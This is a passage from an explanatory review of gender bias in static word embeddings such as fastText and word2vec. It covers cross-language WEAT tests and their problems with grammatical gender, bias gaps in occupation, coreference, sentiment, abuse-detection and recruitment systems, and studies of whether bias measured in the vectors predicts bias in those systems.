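Most comparisons between languages start by translating an English test. Lauscher and Glavaš (2019), in *Are We Consistently Biased?*, translated WEAT into six languages by machine and had native speakers correct the results. They applied the tests to fastText vectors trained on each language's Wikipedia. The first three columns below are gender tests, where a positive score follows the stereotype. The last column tests whether musical instruments are more pleasant than weapons. Asterisks mark results that were not significant:

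| Language | Career and family | Maths and arts | Science and arts | Instruments and weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.83 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.55 |
| German | 1.59 | 0.46* | 0.05* | 1.25 |
| Spanish | 1.67 | 1.47 | 1.16 | 1.47 |
| Italian | 1.72 | 1.00 | 0.10* | 1.36 |
| Croatian | 1.83 | 0.72* | 0.13* | 1.10 |
| Russian | 1.87 | 0.59* | 0.37* | 1.46 |
| Turkish | 1.85 | −0.88 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

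The career–family test represents men and women by first names such as "Paul" and "Lisa", which the researchers left in English. Its scores look very consistent, but in Turkish they measure the associations that mostly foreign names have in Wikipedia, so they are poor evidence about how Turkish text portrays women and men in general.

The other two gender tests use words such as "brother" and "woman", and their results are erratic. Turkish scores −0.88 for maths and arts but 1.72 for science and arts. Spanish scores 1.16 for science and arts, while Italian, a closely related language, scores 0.10.

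Grammatical gender is one likely reason. When a translation had male and female forms, as with the German "Freund" and "Freundin" (friend), the translators included both. That doesn't help with abstract nouns, which have only one gender. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) point out that the Spanish nouns on both sides of these tests are almost all feminine. "Ciencia" (science) and "geometría" (geometry) are feminine, and so are "escultura" (sculpture) and "novela" (novel).

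WEAT subtracts one side from the other, so the grammatical effect would cancel if every noun on both sides were feminine. A single masculine noun would leave a difference. Suppose grammar moves feminine nouns 0.05 toward female and masculine nouns 0.05 toward male. In Spanish, "dance" can be "danza", which is feminine, or "baile", which is masculine. In a list of eight arts words, choosing "baile" instead of "danza" moves the average by 0.10 / 8 = 0.0125 toward male, which is about as large as the male lean Bailey and colleagues found for English trait words.

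Mixing grammatical genders within a word list also spreads out its scores. WEAT divides by that spread, so the measured effect of a real stereotype can shrink toward zero. Grammar could therefore produce the low German scores that Lauscher and Glavaš attribute to less biased German texts.

Some translations fail for simpler reasons. "Amy" is an uncommon name in Spanish-speaking countries and suggests a higher social class there. "Arma de fuego" (firearm) is three words, so it has no entry in a table of single words, and people usually say "armas" instead.

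Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues made their own tests for a study of Spanish hate-speech detection, replacing many abstract nouns with adjectives that have masculine and feminine forms, such as "científico" and "científica" (scientific). Using both forms balances grammatical gender, but it also changes what the test measures, since an association with "scientific" is not quite the same as an association with "science".

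Recent work on Indian languages has also moved away from translated lists. *BhashaKritika* (2025), a project that generates training text for Indian languages, includes hand-compiled Hindi WEAT lists that cover caste, religion and region as well as gender. *Cross-Lingual Probing and Community-Grounded Analysis of Gender Bias in Low-Resource Bengali* (2026) reports that methods designed for English work poorly when applied directly to Bengali. The Bengali study concerns large language models, and the Hindi lists were used to check generated text, so neither shows how biased the published fastText vectors are.

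### Is fastText less biased than word2vec?

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues cite Lauscher and Glavaš for the finding that fastText resists bias better than word2vec. The original comparison doesn't support this for gender. Lauscher and Glavaš trained several kinds of embedding on the English Wikipedia and obtained these effect sizes:

| Test | word2vec (CBOW) | GloVe | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|
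| Career and family | 1.78 | 1.75 | 1.83 |
| Maths and arts | 1.28 | 1.16 | 1.30 |
| Science and arts | 0.39 | 1.28 | 1.30 |

fastText has the highest score in every row, though most of the differences are tiny. Lauscher and Glavaš did suggest that subwords might make fastText more resilient, but their contrast was mainly with GloVe, which showed bias on all ten of their tests. fastText showed significant bias on six. The four exceptions concern race and age, and word2vec showed no significant bias on those either. Since word2vec has no subwords, they are unlikely to be the explanation.

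### Language and implicit associations in 25 languages

If word vectors reflect speakers' stereotypes, people whose languages have stronger gender associations in their vectors should hold stronger associations themselves. Lewis and Lupyan (2020), in *Gender stereotypes are reflected in the distributional structure of 25 languages*, tested this with Implicit Association Test results from about 657,000 people in 39 countries. The test measured how readily people pair men with careers and women with family. Lewis and Lupyan matched each country with its most widely spoken language and computed the same association from fastText vectors.

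The study used generic words such as "man" and "woman" instead of names, and native speakers translated the lists into almost every language studied. To limit the effect of grammatical gender, the study compared words of the same gender where both forms existed, for example "hombre" (man) with "niños" (children, masculine) and "mujer" (woman) with "niñas" (children, feminine).

The gender association in the vectors correlated with people's implicit associations at 0.48 across 25 languages for Wikipedia, and at 0.50 across 20 languages for film and television subtitles. The first figure is imprecise because the sample is small, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.11 to 0.74. The languages are also not fully independent, since they belong to just eight families. People's direct ratings of their own associations did not correlate significantly with the association in the vectors.

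Part of the Wikipedia result could have come from articles translated between languages. When Lewis and Lupyan retrained the vectors without them, the correlation rose to 0.60.

Implicit associations did not differ detectably between speakers of the 12 languages with grammatical gender and speakers of the 13 without it. They tended to be stronger in languages where a larger share of 20 job titles had separate male and female forms, like "waiter" and "waitress" (a correlation of 0.57).

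The paper's table of results shows that languages with more such titles also have more strongly gendered vectors for job titles, with correlations of 0.60 and 0.77. That is close to true by definition, because a word that means "female waiter" should lean female. For the career–family association, the correlations are only 0.28 and 0.18, and neither is significant. The paper's text, however, presents 0.60 and 0.77 as the correlations for career–gender associations.

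Lewis and Lupyan acknowledge that their study can't show whether language shapes people's associations or reflects them. Countries with older populations also had stronger implicit associations (a correlation of 0.61), though the vectors still predicted people's scores after the researchers controlled for age and national income. Everyone took the test in English, whatever their first language, and the study used Hindi to represent all of India.

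A second comparison stays within English, so translation and grammatical gender can't explain its result. Lewis and Lupyan trained fastText on equal amounts of British and American English and examined 31 implicit association tests, most of them unrelated to gender. Associations that were stronger in the American vectors than in the British ones tended to be stronger in American participants too, and vice versa. The correlation was modest, at 0.3.

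### What cannot be compared across languages

A higher WEAT score in one language than in another does not show that its speakers or texts are more sexist. Lauscher and Glavaš describe the bias in the instruments and weapons test as universally accepted, yet the score falls from 1.55 in English to 0.83 in Turkish. Turkish speakers presumably don't like weapons more than English speakers do. The Turkish Wikipedia is one of the smallest in the study, and its vectors or the translated word lists may be less sensitive, which would affect the gender tests too.

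Turkish, Finnish and Persian each use one pronoun for both "he" and "she". Six of the sixteen gender words that Lewis and Lupyan started from are pronouns, so a direct translation puts the same three words in both the female and male lists. In their version of WEAT, this lowers the highest possible effect size from 2 to about 1.6 (original calculation). Such a language can therefore score lower than English even if its other words are just as gendered.

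The share of words that lean male is even harder to compare across languages. In Spanish, it would largely reflect how many common nouns and adjectives are grammatically masculine, so a lower share than in English could simply mean that many of these words are feminine.

Removing a grammatical direction doesn't work for every language. The method of Zhou and colleagues needs two groups of nouns, masculine and feminine, and would have to be extended for German, which also has neuter nouns. *Grammatical Gender, Neo-Whorfianism, and Word Embeddings* (2019) notes that the Bantu languages of Africa can have tens of noun classes. The classes in Swahili, a Bantu language, don't divide nouns into masculine and feminine, so there is no equivalent direction to subtract. Lewis and Lupyan planned to include Zulu, another Bantu language, but dropped it because they lacked usable vectors. Their final sample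 has no language from sub-Saharan Africa, although fastText vectors are available for several such languages.

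## Gender gaps in systems built on static embeddings

Search engines and CV-ranking software show users a ranking, a label or a score computed from word vectors, usually with rules the software has learned from labelled examples. This computation can strengthen, cancel or reverse a gender association in the vectors. The main experiments on complete systems date from 2018 and 2019, so their results describe the software of that time.

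### From vector to decision

A common design averages the vectors of all the words in a text and passes the result to a linear classifier. The classifier multiplies each number in the average by a weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability. Training changes the weights but not the word vectors, so words with similar vectors have similar effects on the output.

Suppose each word has only two numbers, one for surgery as a topic and one for gender, with positive values for female. A classifier that has learned to recognise surgeons from their biographies might compute

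score = 6 × topic − 5 × gender − 2.5

probability of "surgeon" = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A very short biography contains three words about surgery, whose vectors add up to (2, 0), and one further word:

| Fourth word | Its vector | Average of the four | Score | Probability of "surgeon" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| he | (0, −0.8) | (0.5, −0.2) | 1.5 | 82% |
| she | (0, 0.8) | (0.5, 0.2) | −0.5 | 38% |
| fraternity | (0, −0.4) | (0.5, −0.1) | 1.0 | 73% |
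| sorority | (0, 0.4) | (0.5, 0.1) | 0 | 50% |

The last two rows show why deleting pronouns may not be enough. "Sorority" lowers the score, even if it appeared in none of the training biographies, because its vector partly resembles that of "she". A bag-of-words classifier, which works from a plain list of the words in a text, would have no weight for a word absent from its training data. Pretrained vectors extend what the classifier learned about "she" to every word with a similar vector.

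The classifier treats "surgeon" as a label and doesn't use its vector in this calculation, so whether the word leans male has no direct effect. It would matter in a search engine that ranks pages by their similarity to the query "surgeon", as in the hypothetical search described by Bolukbasi and colleagues.

### What the training labels contribute

The weight of −5 comes from the labels. If most surgeons in the training biographies are men, the gender number helps predict who is a surgeon, and training gives it a negative weight. If half the people in every occupation are women and their biographies are otherwise alike, the number doesn't help and its weight should end up near zero. All four biographies in the table would then have a probability of 62%. If most of the surgeons were women, the weight would be positive and "she" would raise the score.

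In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) tested how imbalance in the training labels affects racial gaps. They trained classifiers to label tweets as happy or sad, using equal numbers of tweets in African American and Standard American English and varying only the mix within each label. When both labels had an even mix, the classifier's recall (the share of cases it correctly identifies) differed by 0.19 between the two groups. When 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad tweets were in African American English, the gap rose to 0.45. The same software turned the tweets into vectors throughout, so the imbalance in the labels more than doubled the gap.

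A classifier can also treat groups differently even when none of its training examples concern them. Sweeney and Najafian (2019), in *A Transparent Framework for Evaluating Unintended Demographic Bias in Word Embeddings*, trained a linear classifier on a published list of positive and negative words, then applied it to words for nationalities. They measured how unevenly predicted negativity was spread across the nationalities, where 0 means they all scored the same. The unevenness was 0.62 with GloVe and 0.19 with word2vec. The labels and the type of classifier were the same, so the difference came from the vectors.

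Sweeney and Najafian tested nationality and religion but not gender. Their method would probably score female words as more positive, since Rozado found that pleasant words lean female in most embeddings. The effect may be less consistent in longer texts. *Joint Multiclass Debiasing of Word Embeddings* (2020) reports a test in which researchers trained sentiment classifiers on film reviews without religious terms, then added such terms to the test sentences. The added words changed the scores considerably, but in no consistent direction.

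### Predicting occupations from biographies

The best-known test of a complete system uses online biographies. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 biographies from Common Crawl, covering 28 occupations. They removed the first sentence of each biography, which names the occupation, and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest.

The study compared three classifiers. Two were linear classifiers of the same kind. One used a bag of words, with no pretrained vectors, and the other used the average of the fastText vectors for the distinct words in the biography. The third was a neural network that also started from fastText vectors but read the words in order and learned which ones to emphasise.

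For each occupation, De-Arteaga and colleagues subtracted the classifier's recall for men from its recall for women. They then checked whether this gap followed the share of women in the occupation:

| Input | Correlation with share of women, full text | Same, without names and pronouns | Predictions that change when gender words are swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.85 | 0.74 | 5.5% |
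| Averaged fastText vectors | 0.86 | 0.71 | 12.2% |
| Neural network with fastText | 0.82 | 0.74 | 4.6% |

With all three inputs, the classifiers recognised an occupation more reliably in biographies of its majority gender. The pattern was almost as strong with a bag of words, so it does not require pretrained vectors. A bag-of-words classifier can learn from the labelled biographies alone that "she" is common in those of nurses.

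These correlations show how closely the gap follows the share of women, not how large it is. Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the experiment with 393,423 of the biographies and reported the size. They combined the 28 gaps into a root mean square, a kind of average that gives large gaps extra weight:

| Input | Accuracy | Average gap in recall |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 78.2% | 0.203 |
| fastText vectors, added up | 78.1% | 0.184 |
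| BERT | 80.9% | 0.184 |

The gap was slightly larger with a bag of words, which uses no pretrained model, than with fastText. BERT, a language model that computes a new vector for each word in context, did no better than fastText. Comparing the bag of words with fastText comes close to isolating the effect of using fastText, since the biographies and the type of classifier stay the same. It does not isolate the effect of gender association within fastText, because a bag of words differs from a set of vectors in many other ways.

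The last column of the first table shows the share of predictions that changed when De-Arteaga and colleagues exchanged "she" for "he", "Mrs" for "Mr" and so on. The share was more than twice as high with averaged fastText vectors as with a bag of words. However, they also removed first names from the swapped biographies, so some predictions may have changed for that reason. The neural network had the lowest share although it used fastText too, so how a system combines the vectors matters as well as what they contain.

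### What remains without names and pronouns

De-Arteaga and colleagues also trained and tested the classifiers on biographies with first names and eleven gendered words, such as "she", "his" and "Mr", removed. The gaps shrank and accuracy stayed about the same. But some occupations still had large gaps, and the gaps still correlated with the share of women in each occupation.

The remaining text contains clues to gender. On a sample with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation, a classifier predicted a person's gender from the shortened biography with 65.5% accuracy using a bag of words and 68.2% using the neural network, compared with 50% for random guessing. The network relied most on the words "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female".

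One result supports the idea that word vectors let a classifier apply what it has learned to new words. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained the neural network on biographies without "she", then tested it on biographies that contained the word. It gave "she" even more weight than a network that had seen the word in training. They attribute this to the embeddings, which let the network respond to unfamiliar words. The weights show which words the network emphasised, but not how much each one changed the prediction.

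Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019) found in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* that standard debiasing can make the gaps in this task worse, so altering the vectors is not a simple remedy either.

### How a classifier can widen an imbalance

If a recruiter uses such a classifier to find candidates, unequal recall can make a minority smaller. Let π be the share of women in an occupation, r_f the classifier's recall for women and r_m its recall for men. The share of women among the people it correctly identifies is

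π r_f / [π r_f + (1 − π) r_m]

In the test data, 14.6% of surgeons were women. The bag-of-words classifier recognised 54.5% of the female surgeons and 71% of the male ones, which gives

0.146 × 0.545 / (0.146 × 0.545 + 0.854 × 0.71) = 0.116

Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons but 11.6% of those the classifier correctly identified as surgeons. De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that the smaller gender group's share shrinks in this way whenever the classifier has lower recall for that group. This can also happen to men in mostly female occupations.

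De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that the loss can build up if each classifier's output becomes the next one's pool of candidates. If the surgeon figures stayed constant, the share of women would fall to 9.2% after two rounds and 1.2% after ten (original calculation). The imbalances also widened when the researchers simulated ten rounds with their neural network, letting the gap in recall grow as the minority shrank.

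The drop in a single round is simple arithmetic, but the ten-round decline depends on assumptions that a real labour market would rarely meet. People whom one classifier misses stay in the profession, and new graduates enter it. The calculation also leaves out people wrongly labelled as surgeons, whom a recruiter would see in the same list. The surgeon figures come from the classifier without pretrained vectors, so they illustrate a risk of biased classifiers in general rather than one specific to fastText.

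### Working out whom a pronoun refers to

Coreference resolution means finding the person or thing that a word refers to. Programs use it as a step in tasks such as extracting facts from text. In "The carpenter thanked the receptionist because she had found the keys", "she" refers to the receptionist. A program should give the same answer if "she" is changed to "he".

*Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduced WinoBias, a test of 3,160 sentences of this kind. It covers 40 occupations and uses US labour statistics for the share of women in each. A sentence is stereotypical if the pronoun matches the majority gender of the occupation it refers to, and anti-stereotypical if it doesn't. In half the sentences, including the example above, a reader has to understand the situation to tell whom the pronoun refers to. In the other half, grammar helps too,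 as in "The carpenter found the receptionist and then thanked her for the coffee."

Zhao and colleagues tested three systems. The gaps below are differences in F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall:

| System | Source of gender information | Gap without grammatical clues | Gap with grammatical clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, hand-written rules | Counts of nouns in male and female contexts | 34.5 | 21.2 |
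| Berkeley, learned from chosen features | The same kind of counts | 4.6 | 10.7 |
| University of Washington, neural network | GloVe vectors | 27.2 | 11.3 |

Every system did better on stereotypical sentences than on anti-stereotypical ones. On sentences without grammatical clues, the neural network scored 74.9 when they were stereotypical and 47.7 when they were anti-stereotypical. The average gap of 21.1 in the paper's abstract comes from the development half of the data. On the test half, shown here, the average gap is 18.3 (original calculation).

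The system with the largest gaps on WinoBias uses no word embeddings, so a large gap is not by itself evidence that embeddings caused it. The systems also differ in almost every other respect, so comparing them cannot isolate GloVe's contribution. The training text is another likely cause. In OntoNotes, the documents on which developers trained such systems, over 80% of the people and characters referred to with gendered pronouns are male, and mentions of men are more than twice as likely as mentions of women to include a job title.

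Retraining the neural network gives better evidence about what causes its gender gap. Zhao and colleagues found that the gap narrowed when they replaced GloVe with debiased vectors, and also when they added a gender-swapped copy of the training text. Both the vectors and the training text therefore seem to contribute.

The sentences in WinoBias are deliberately difficult. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the genders in ordinary OntoNotes documents, the neural network's score fell only from 66.4 to 65.9, and the Berkeley system's from 61.3 to 60.3. Most text contains other clues to who "she" is. The 27-point gap on WinoBias shows how the system behaves when those clues are weak, not how often it makes mistakes about women in everyday use.

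Another team, working at the same time, tested three coreference systems on a similar set of sentences called Winogender. Its paper, also titled *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018), reports that the systems' bias for each occupation correlated with employment statistics.

Adding context-dependent vectors did not solve the problem. *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2019) reports results for a system that combined GloVe with ELMo, an early model that produces such vectors. The system was more accurate on OntoNotes, but its gap on sentences without grammatical clues was 29.6, slightly above that of the earlier neural network. On sentences with grammatical clues, the gap was 7.1.

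### Scoring emotion in more than 200 systems

Sentiment analysis estimates how positive or emotional a text is. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, tested 219 entries from 50 teams in a competition to score tweets. They wrote pairs of sentences such as "My daughter feels devastated" and "My son feels devastated", which should have the same score on a scale from 0 to 1. Each entry predicted either positive sentiment or the intensity of one emotion. The table shows how many entries consistently gave one gender higher scores across 1,584 comparisons:

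| Predicted quality | Higher for women | Higher for men | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 21 | 13 | 12 |
| Fear | 12 | 23 | 11 |
| Joy | 25 | 8 | 12 |
| Sadness | 18 | 16 | 12 |
| Positive sentiment | 22 | 9 | 5 |

Of the 219 entries, 167 (76%) gave one gender higher scores, but which gender varied. More entries gave women higher scores for joy and positive sentiment, which fits how pleasant words lean female in many embeddings. More gave men higher scores for fear.

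The differences were mostly small. In entries that significantly favoured one gender, they averaged no more than 0.03, though a single pair of sentences could differ by as much as 0.34. With so many comparisons, even a tiny difference is significant if it is consistent. An entry could also be more sensitive to gender without showing a significant difference, if its differences didn't consistently favour one gender. In the anger task, the scores of such entries typically differed by about 0.04 within a pair, compared with less than 0.02 in the entries that consistently favoured one gender. Many of the entries without a significant difference also performed poorly on real tweets.

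The study can't show how much of this came from word embeddings. The teams combined different algorithms, emotion dictionaries, labelled tweets and pretrained models, and Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not have enough information to separate the effect of each.

They examined one simple system of their own that learned only from the words in the labelled tweets. It also showed a small gender bias, which must have come from those tweets. It gave men higher scores for anger, whereas the competition entries more often gave women higher ones. So in many entries, the bias in the labels did not determine which gender scored higher. Those entries' other resources or learning methods probably outweighed it, but the word vectors are only one possible cause.

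### Detecting abusive language

Park, Shin and Fung (2018) ran the clearest test of what the vectors add, in *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*. They trained three types of neural network to detect abuse, starting each with word2vec vectors from Google News, fastText vectors from Wikipedia or random vectors. Random vectors contain no gender association, so any gap in the networks that start with them must come from the labelled tweets.

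Park and colleagues trained their networks on two sets of tweets. One had 18,000 tweets, which its creators had found by searching for terms such as "feminazi", and a third of them were labelled sexist. The other had 60,000 tweets labelled for abuse in general. They then tested the networks on 1,152 artificial sentences that differed only in words such as "woman" and "man".

The table gives the difference between the genders in false alarms, meaning harmless sentences that the network labelled abusive. The figures are in percentage points, averaged over the three networks (original calculation):

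| Starting vectors | Trained on sexist tweets | Trained on abusive tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 20.1 | 3.1 |
| word2vec | 27.4 | 2.8 |
| fastText | 32.5 | 0.8 |

After training on the sexist tweets, all the networks wrongly flagged sentences as sexist more often when they mentioned women. They could flag "You are a good woman", for example. Words for women were common in the tweets labelled sexist, and there were too few harmless examples to balance them. This imbalance produced a gap of 20 points even with random vectors, and fastText added another 12.

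With the larger and more carefully collected set, the same fastText vectors gave the smallest gap of the three. Whether pretrained vectors widen or narrow a gap can therefore depend on the labels. The choice of tweets affected the gap much more than the choice of vectors did.

The extra 12 points may not all come from gender association in fastText. The networks trained on sexist tweets did poorly on the artificial sentences, especially with random vectors. A network that barely responds to unfamiliar sentences will also respond less to gender, so its gap may be small because of poor performance rather than less gender bias. The two pretrained embeddings, fastText and word2vec, differ in both algorithm and training text, so fastText's higher figure can't be attributed to subwords.

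### The same tasks with newer models

Recent studies of these tasks often test language models without including static vectors. Gender still affects the results:

- **Biographies:** *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) reports that a Llama model predicted occupations more accurately when the person's first name matched the stereotype.
- **Pronouns:** *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) added mistakes typical of language learners to WinoBias sentences. Accuracy fell by 9 to 11 points on anti-stereotypical sentences, about twice as much as on stereotypical ones.
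- **Emotion:** In *No LLM is Free From Bias* (2025), four language models rated emotions as marginally more intense when the sentence was about a woman.
- **Hate speech:** *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) found that three of four models missed hateful statements more often when they targeted women, by up to 8.3 percentage points. The older classifiers of Park and colleagues had instead been too quick to find abuse in harmless sentences about women.

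Figures from other studies are hard to compare with the fastText results. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) gives an average gap in recall of 0.285 for Llama 3.1 on the biographies, well above the 0.184 for fastText. But Llama was prompted, whereas the fastText classifier was trained on about 256,000 labelled biographies. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026), which tests 16 open language models on the same task, measures how much the predicted occupations of women and men differ overall. Even a perfect classifier would have a gap on that measure, because the women and men in the data have different occupations.

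A direct comparison is available for recruitment. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, tested fastText, GloVe and seven newer models on 24,000 synthetic CVs. They trained a neural network to score candidates from a short biography and facts such as education and experience. The training scores were deliberately biased by gender, to imitate past hiring decisions, but the dataset also has unbiased scores. By those, the best 100 candidates in the test set were 51 women and 49 men. The table shows how many of them each system placed in its own top 100, calculated from the published recall figures:

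| Embedding | Women found, full text | Men found, full text | Women found, gender words removed | Men found, gender words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | 21 of 51 | 48 of 49 | 33 of 51 | 41 of 49 |
| GloVe | 18 of 51 | 48 of 49 | 31 of 51 | 40 of 49 |
| BERT | 20 of 51 | 45 of 49 | 34 of 51 | 40 of 49 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 24 of 51 | 47 of 49 | 36 of 51 | 42 of 49 |

With the full text, all nine systems missed more than half of the best women and almost none of the best men. fastText and GloVe had the widest gaps, but only by a few candidates. Removing names, pronouns and titles helped much more than replacing fastText with a newer model. With fastText, removing them raised the number of women found from 21 to 33, while switching to OpenAI's model raised it only to 24.

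Even without those words, a separate classifier could identify a candidate's gender with 74.5% accuracy from fastText and 80.2% from OpenAI's larger model. fastText revealed the least about gender of all nine embeddings, yet it had one of the wider gender gaps in candidates found. The amount of gender information in an embedding is therefore a poor guide to how unequal the ranking will be.

Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys put the bias into the training scores, so their experiment mainly shows how readily a system can reproduce biased decisions when its input reveals gender. It doesn't isolate bias that was already in the embeddings. The small differences between embeddings are also uncertain, because the researchers tuned each system separately and didn't give fairness the same weight in all of them.

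## Whether bias measured in the vectors predicts bias in the system

The recruitment test compared nine finished embeddings that differ in algorithm, training text and age, so it can't isolate the effect of bias in the vectors. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues came closer to isolating that effect by making one embedding at a time more or less biased and checking whether the gap in the system built on it changed too.

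Much research depended on whether bias in the vectors predicts bias in the system. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues (2021) cite a survey in which a third of the papers on bias in language technology were about word embeddings, and they counted 34 conference papers since January 2020 that used WEAT or its version for sentences. Yet they knew of no study confirming that a lower bias score in the vectors makes a system fairer.

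### Raising and lowering bias on purpose

Goldfarb-Tarrant and her co-authors trained word2vec (skip-gram) and fastText vectors on Wikipedia for pronoun resolution, and on English and Spanish tweets for hate-speech detection. They then changed the bias in two ways:

- **Resampling the text:** To lower bias, they deleted some stereotypical sentences, such as "She was a talented housekeeper", and retrained the vectors. To raise it, they deleted sentences such as "He was a talented housekeeper". They removed less than 5% of the text.
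- **Moving the vectors:** An algorithm called Attract-Repel pulls chosen pairs of words together and pushes others apart in a finished embedding. To lower bias, it moved "she" toward "analyst" and away from "housekeeper". To raise bias, it did the reverse.

The words they altered were those in the WEAT lists plus their nearest neighbours, 200 to 400 words in all.

For each version of the English vectors, the researchers computed three WEAT effect sizes, which compare career with family, maths with arts, and science with arts. They also trained a new system on each version and measured its gaps in recall and in precision (the share of the system's positive answers that are correct). The gaps were between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical WinoBias sentences for pronouns, and between tweets aimed at men and tweets aimed at women, which they had labelled by hand, for English hate speech.

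If WEAT predicts what a system does, the versions with higher scores should have larger gaps. The table shows how the two were related:

| Task and gap | word2vec | fastText |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns in English, precision and recall | Moderate positive correlation | None |
| Hate speech in English, precision | None | None |
| Hate speech in English, recall | None overall | None overall |
| Hate speech against women in Spanish | None | Moderate negative correlation for precision |

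No correlation held across tasks, languages and embedding methods.

The result for recall in English hate speech detection combines two opposite trends. When the researchers moved the vectors, higher WEAT scores went with higher recall for tweets aimed at men relative to those aimed at women, but when they resampled the text, the reverse was true. Both trends were stronger in fastText than in word2vec. The same rise in WEAT can therefore go with opposite changes in a system, depending on how the vectors were changed.

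Before any alteration, recall was 6 points lower for tweets aimed at men, so a relative rise for men would at first have narrowed the gap. Even the positive trend therefore doesn't mean that more bias in the vectors made the system less equal.

The Spanish results are weaker evidence, because there was only one WEAT test for gender, and resampling the text barely changed its score. Hate speech against women was also easier to detect than other hate speech, so there was no disadvantage for WEAT to predict.

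### The same tweets, opposite gaps

The systems differed even when built on unaltered vectors. With fastText, precision on English hate speech was 10 points higher for tweets aimed at men than for tweets aimed at women, so a flagged tweet was more likely to be harmless if it was aimed at a woman. With word2vec, precision was 4 points lower for tweets aimed at men, so the reverse was true.

The training tweets, the classifier and the test were the same, so changing the embedding method alone reversed the gap in precision. But with both methods, recall was 6 points lower for tweets aimed at men. A score that ranked one embedding as more biased than the other might match the difference in the precision gap, but it would wrongly predict a difference in the recall gap.

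This also limits what we can conclude from Park and colleagues' finding that fastText produced the largest gap in false alarms after training on sexist tweets. In both studies, the fastText systems were less reliable when they flagged text about women, but the word2vec systems had that problem only in Park's study. Neither embedding has the same effect across different sets of tweets.

### Do subwords make fastText unpredictable?

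Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues attribute fastText's irregular behaviour to subwords, the pieces from which it builds words. Because words share subwords, deleting sentences that contain "childish" also changes the vector of "child". The effects of changing the text are hard to predict because they spread through thousands of such overlaps, and a word whose own sentences have changed still takes part of its vector from similarly spelled words. The researchers conclude that fastText may be harder to debias than word2vec, and that newer models, which also use subwords, may be harder still.

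Subwords are a reasonable explanation for the fastText results with resampled text, but they don't fit the results with Attract-Repel, which moves the vectors directly. Attract-Repel works on a finished table in which each word has its own vector, so moving "childish" doesn't move "child". If subwords were the whole explanation, fastText should have behaved like word2vec in this half of the experiment. But in the pronoun task, the researchers report no significant correlation for fastText under any conditions.

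In a later experiment, the researchers chose different words and fastText was as predictable as word2vec, which casts more doubt on the subword account.

### Testing the words that the system uses

Katô and Miyao (2024) argue in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* that the earlier study often compared two different biases. WinoBias tests whether a system expects physicians to be men and secretaries to be women. The WEAT lists instead cover careers and school subjects in general, with words such as "salary", "algebra" and "sculpture".

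Goldfarb-Tarrant and her co-authors had considered the career–family test and WinoBias as closely matched as they could be, since both use career words. But a career–family score can rise because all words about work move closer to male words. WinoBias compares one job with another, so a shift that affects "carpenter" and "receptionist" equally gives the system no new basis for choosing between them.

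Katô and Miyao therefore took the words from the task data. For pronouns, they used the WinoBias occupations and compared them with "he" and "him" on one side and "she" and "her" on the other. For hate speech, they looked for words that were unusually common in hateful or harmless tweets, and in tweets aimed at men or women, then picked eight of each kind by hand. They made 45 versions of each embedding: the original, 20 trained on resampled text and 24 in which they had moved the vectors.

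The second intrinsic measure is a variant of Sweeney and Najafian's classifier test. For pronouns, a small classifier learns to tell male from female pronouns by their vectors, then rates typically male and typically female jobs. The score depends on how differently it rates the two groups of jobs.

The tables show rank correlations, which measure whether the versions with higher bias scores also had larger gaps. These are the results for fastText:

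| Gap in the system | WEAT, task words | Classifier, task words | WEAT, career and family | WEAT, maths and arts | WEAT, science and arts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns without grammatical clues, precision | 0.91 | 0.66 | −0.10 | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| Pronouns without grammatical clues, recall | 0.91 | 0.67 | −0.09 | −0.10 | −0.11 |
| Pronouns with grammatical clues, precision | 0.88 | 0.57 | −0.17 | −0.21 | −0.20 |
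| Pronouns with grammatical clues, recall | 0.89 | 0.58 | −0.20 | −0.22 | −0.21 |
| Hate speech, precision | −0.14 | −0.08 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.25 |
| Hate speech, recall | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The results for word2vec are similar:

| Gap in the system | WEAT, task words | Classifier, task words | WEAT, career and family | WEAT, maths and arts | WEAT, science and arts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
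| Pronouns without grammatical clues, precision | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Pronouns without grammatical clues, recall | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Pronouns with grammatical clues, precision | 0.91 | 0.60 | −0.11 | −0.13 | −0.16 |
| Pronouns with grammatical clues, recall | 0.90 | 0.59 | −0.09 | −0.10 | −0.14 |
| Hate speech, precision | −0.11 | −0.17 | −0.03 | −0.08 | −0.07 |
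| Hate speech, recall | 0.33 | 0.26 | −0.15 | −0.08 | −0.14 |

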